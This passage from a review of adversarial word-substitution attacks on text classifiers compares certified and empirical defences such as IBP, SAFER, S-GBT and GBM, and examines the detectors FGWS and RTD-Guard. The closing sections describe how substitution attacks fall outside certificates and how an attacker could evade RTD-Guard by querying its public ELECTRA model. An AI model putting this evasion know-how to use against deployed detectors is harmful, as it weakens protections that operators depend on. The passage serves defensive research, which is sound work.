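Mⱼ bounds the slope for coordinate j, and Tⱼₖ bounds the curvature for coordinates j and k. The second sum, which adds the curvature terms, cannot tighten the guarantee, although Bouri and colleagues claim a tighter guarantee than earlier work. With one coordinate, a maximum slope of 2 and a shift of 0.3, the slope term alone limits the change in output to 0.6. Including a maximum curvature of 1 loosens that limit to 0.645. Penalising curvature might still help training.

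The paper also reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, but this is the model's accuracy under the particle swarm attack, and no proof covers those texts. The table gives the accuracy of CNNs on clean text and under that attack. ASCC, another form of adversarial training, searches the region between the vectors of a word's synonyms.

| Defence | IMDB | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|
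| None | 89.7 → 1.4 | 72.6 → 4.9 |
| IBP | 81.7 → 75.9 | 63.1 → 54.8 |
| ATFL | 85.0 → 64.7 | 72.5 → 62.5 |
| SEM | 87.6 → 61.5 | 70.1 → 51.9 |
| ASCC | 84.8 → 74.5 | 69.0 → 58.5 |
| GBM | 90.2 → 84.3 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| S-GBT | 79.4 → 92.3 | 63.3 → 90.7 |

S-GBT's accuracy under attack is measured only on texts that the model classified correctly beforehand, which is why it appears higher than the accuracy without an attack. On Yahoo! Answers, the model classified 63.3% of texts correctly before the attack and 90.7% of those correctly under attack, which is 57.4% of all texts.

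The paper says it counts texts the same way for every defence, but the figures in the other rows are all below the corresponding clean accuracy, which suggests that they are percentages of all texts. If so, S-GBT is worse than GBM in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and attack. If every row instead covers only correctly classified texts, GBM's figure on Yahoo! Answers converts to 49.0% of all texts, and S-GBT is better. We therefore can't tell from the published numbers which method is more robust.

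The comparison seems to hold the permitted substitutions fixed. Bouri and colleagues report that their three attacks take words from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, but they set a common limit of eight neighbours per word. IBP's accuracy on IMDB was 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9% under the three attacks, which would be surprising if the candidate sets differed much. The table is therefore a fairer test of the older defences than results from separate papers, but it probably gives little evidence of how they cope with unfamiliar words.

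### Detecting replaced words

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2021) exploits the tendency of many attacks to choose rare words. Its method, FGWS, replaces rare words with more frequent synonyms. If the model's confidence in its answer then drops sharply, FGWS flags the text as altered.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for words that don't fit their context. They use ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot words that another model had replaced. Their detector works in four steps:

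1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the victim model with the original text and the masked one.
4. It flags the text if the model's confidence in its original answer changes by more than about 0.3.

In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which switched BERT's label from science and technology to world news. Masking the suspicious words restored the correct label with a confidence of 0.96. An unaltered text usually keeps its label when words are masked, because the remaining words contain enough evidence for it.

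The table gives the share of altered texts that each method detects when it also flags 10% of unaltered texts. All the attacks targeted BERT.

| Dataset and detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| AG News, RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB, FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| IMDB, RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
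| Yelp, FGWS | 84.7% | 88.9% | 62.4% | 79.7% |
| Yelp, RTD-Guard | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

FGWS detects PWWS best and does much worse on BAE, whose language model tends to propose common words. A defence that suits one source of candidate words can therefore work much less well against another. RTD-Guard doesn't have this weakness here, probably because ELECTRA was trained on replacements from a masked language model, the kind of model BAE also uses. RTD-Guard's success on TFAdjusted also fits Chiang and Lee's finding that this attack often produces phrases such as "oil marketed".

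RTD-Guard is also fast, processing 2,444 news texts in 35 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the victim model alone. False alarms could be a bigger problem than running time. If one text in a thousand is an attack, a detector that flags 10% of ordinary texts will produce about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

### Attacks outside a defence's assumptions

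A robustness certificate covers only the word substitutions it assumes. Ye and colleagues certified SAFER's accuracy at 87.35% and infer that TextFooler could not push it lower, whereas TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy to 20.1%. This holds only if TextFooler uses SAFER's synonym table. That table requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between words, while TextFooler's paper allows 0.7, so the certificate would not cover some of TextFooler's usual swaps. It also would not cover HowNet's swap of "pie" for "cheese", or any word that BAE or CLARE inserts. The certificates by Jia and colleagues don't cover insertions or deletions either.

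Adding more words to the lists would cover more attacks, but IBP's ranges would widen and SAFER's sets would overlap less. More of the permitted texts would also differ from the original in their correct label, and a certified model would still have to give them the original's label. A defender therefore has to decide which changes should not change the answer before a certificate can be useful.

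An attacker can adapt to a detector, but Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on texts from attacks that took no account of it. RTD-Guard's ELECTRA model is public, so an attacker could run it during the search and reject any word it marks as suspicious. The attack would then have fewer words to choose from and would probably succeed less often, as TextFooler did under stricter limits. The published detection rates don't show how large the drop would be.
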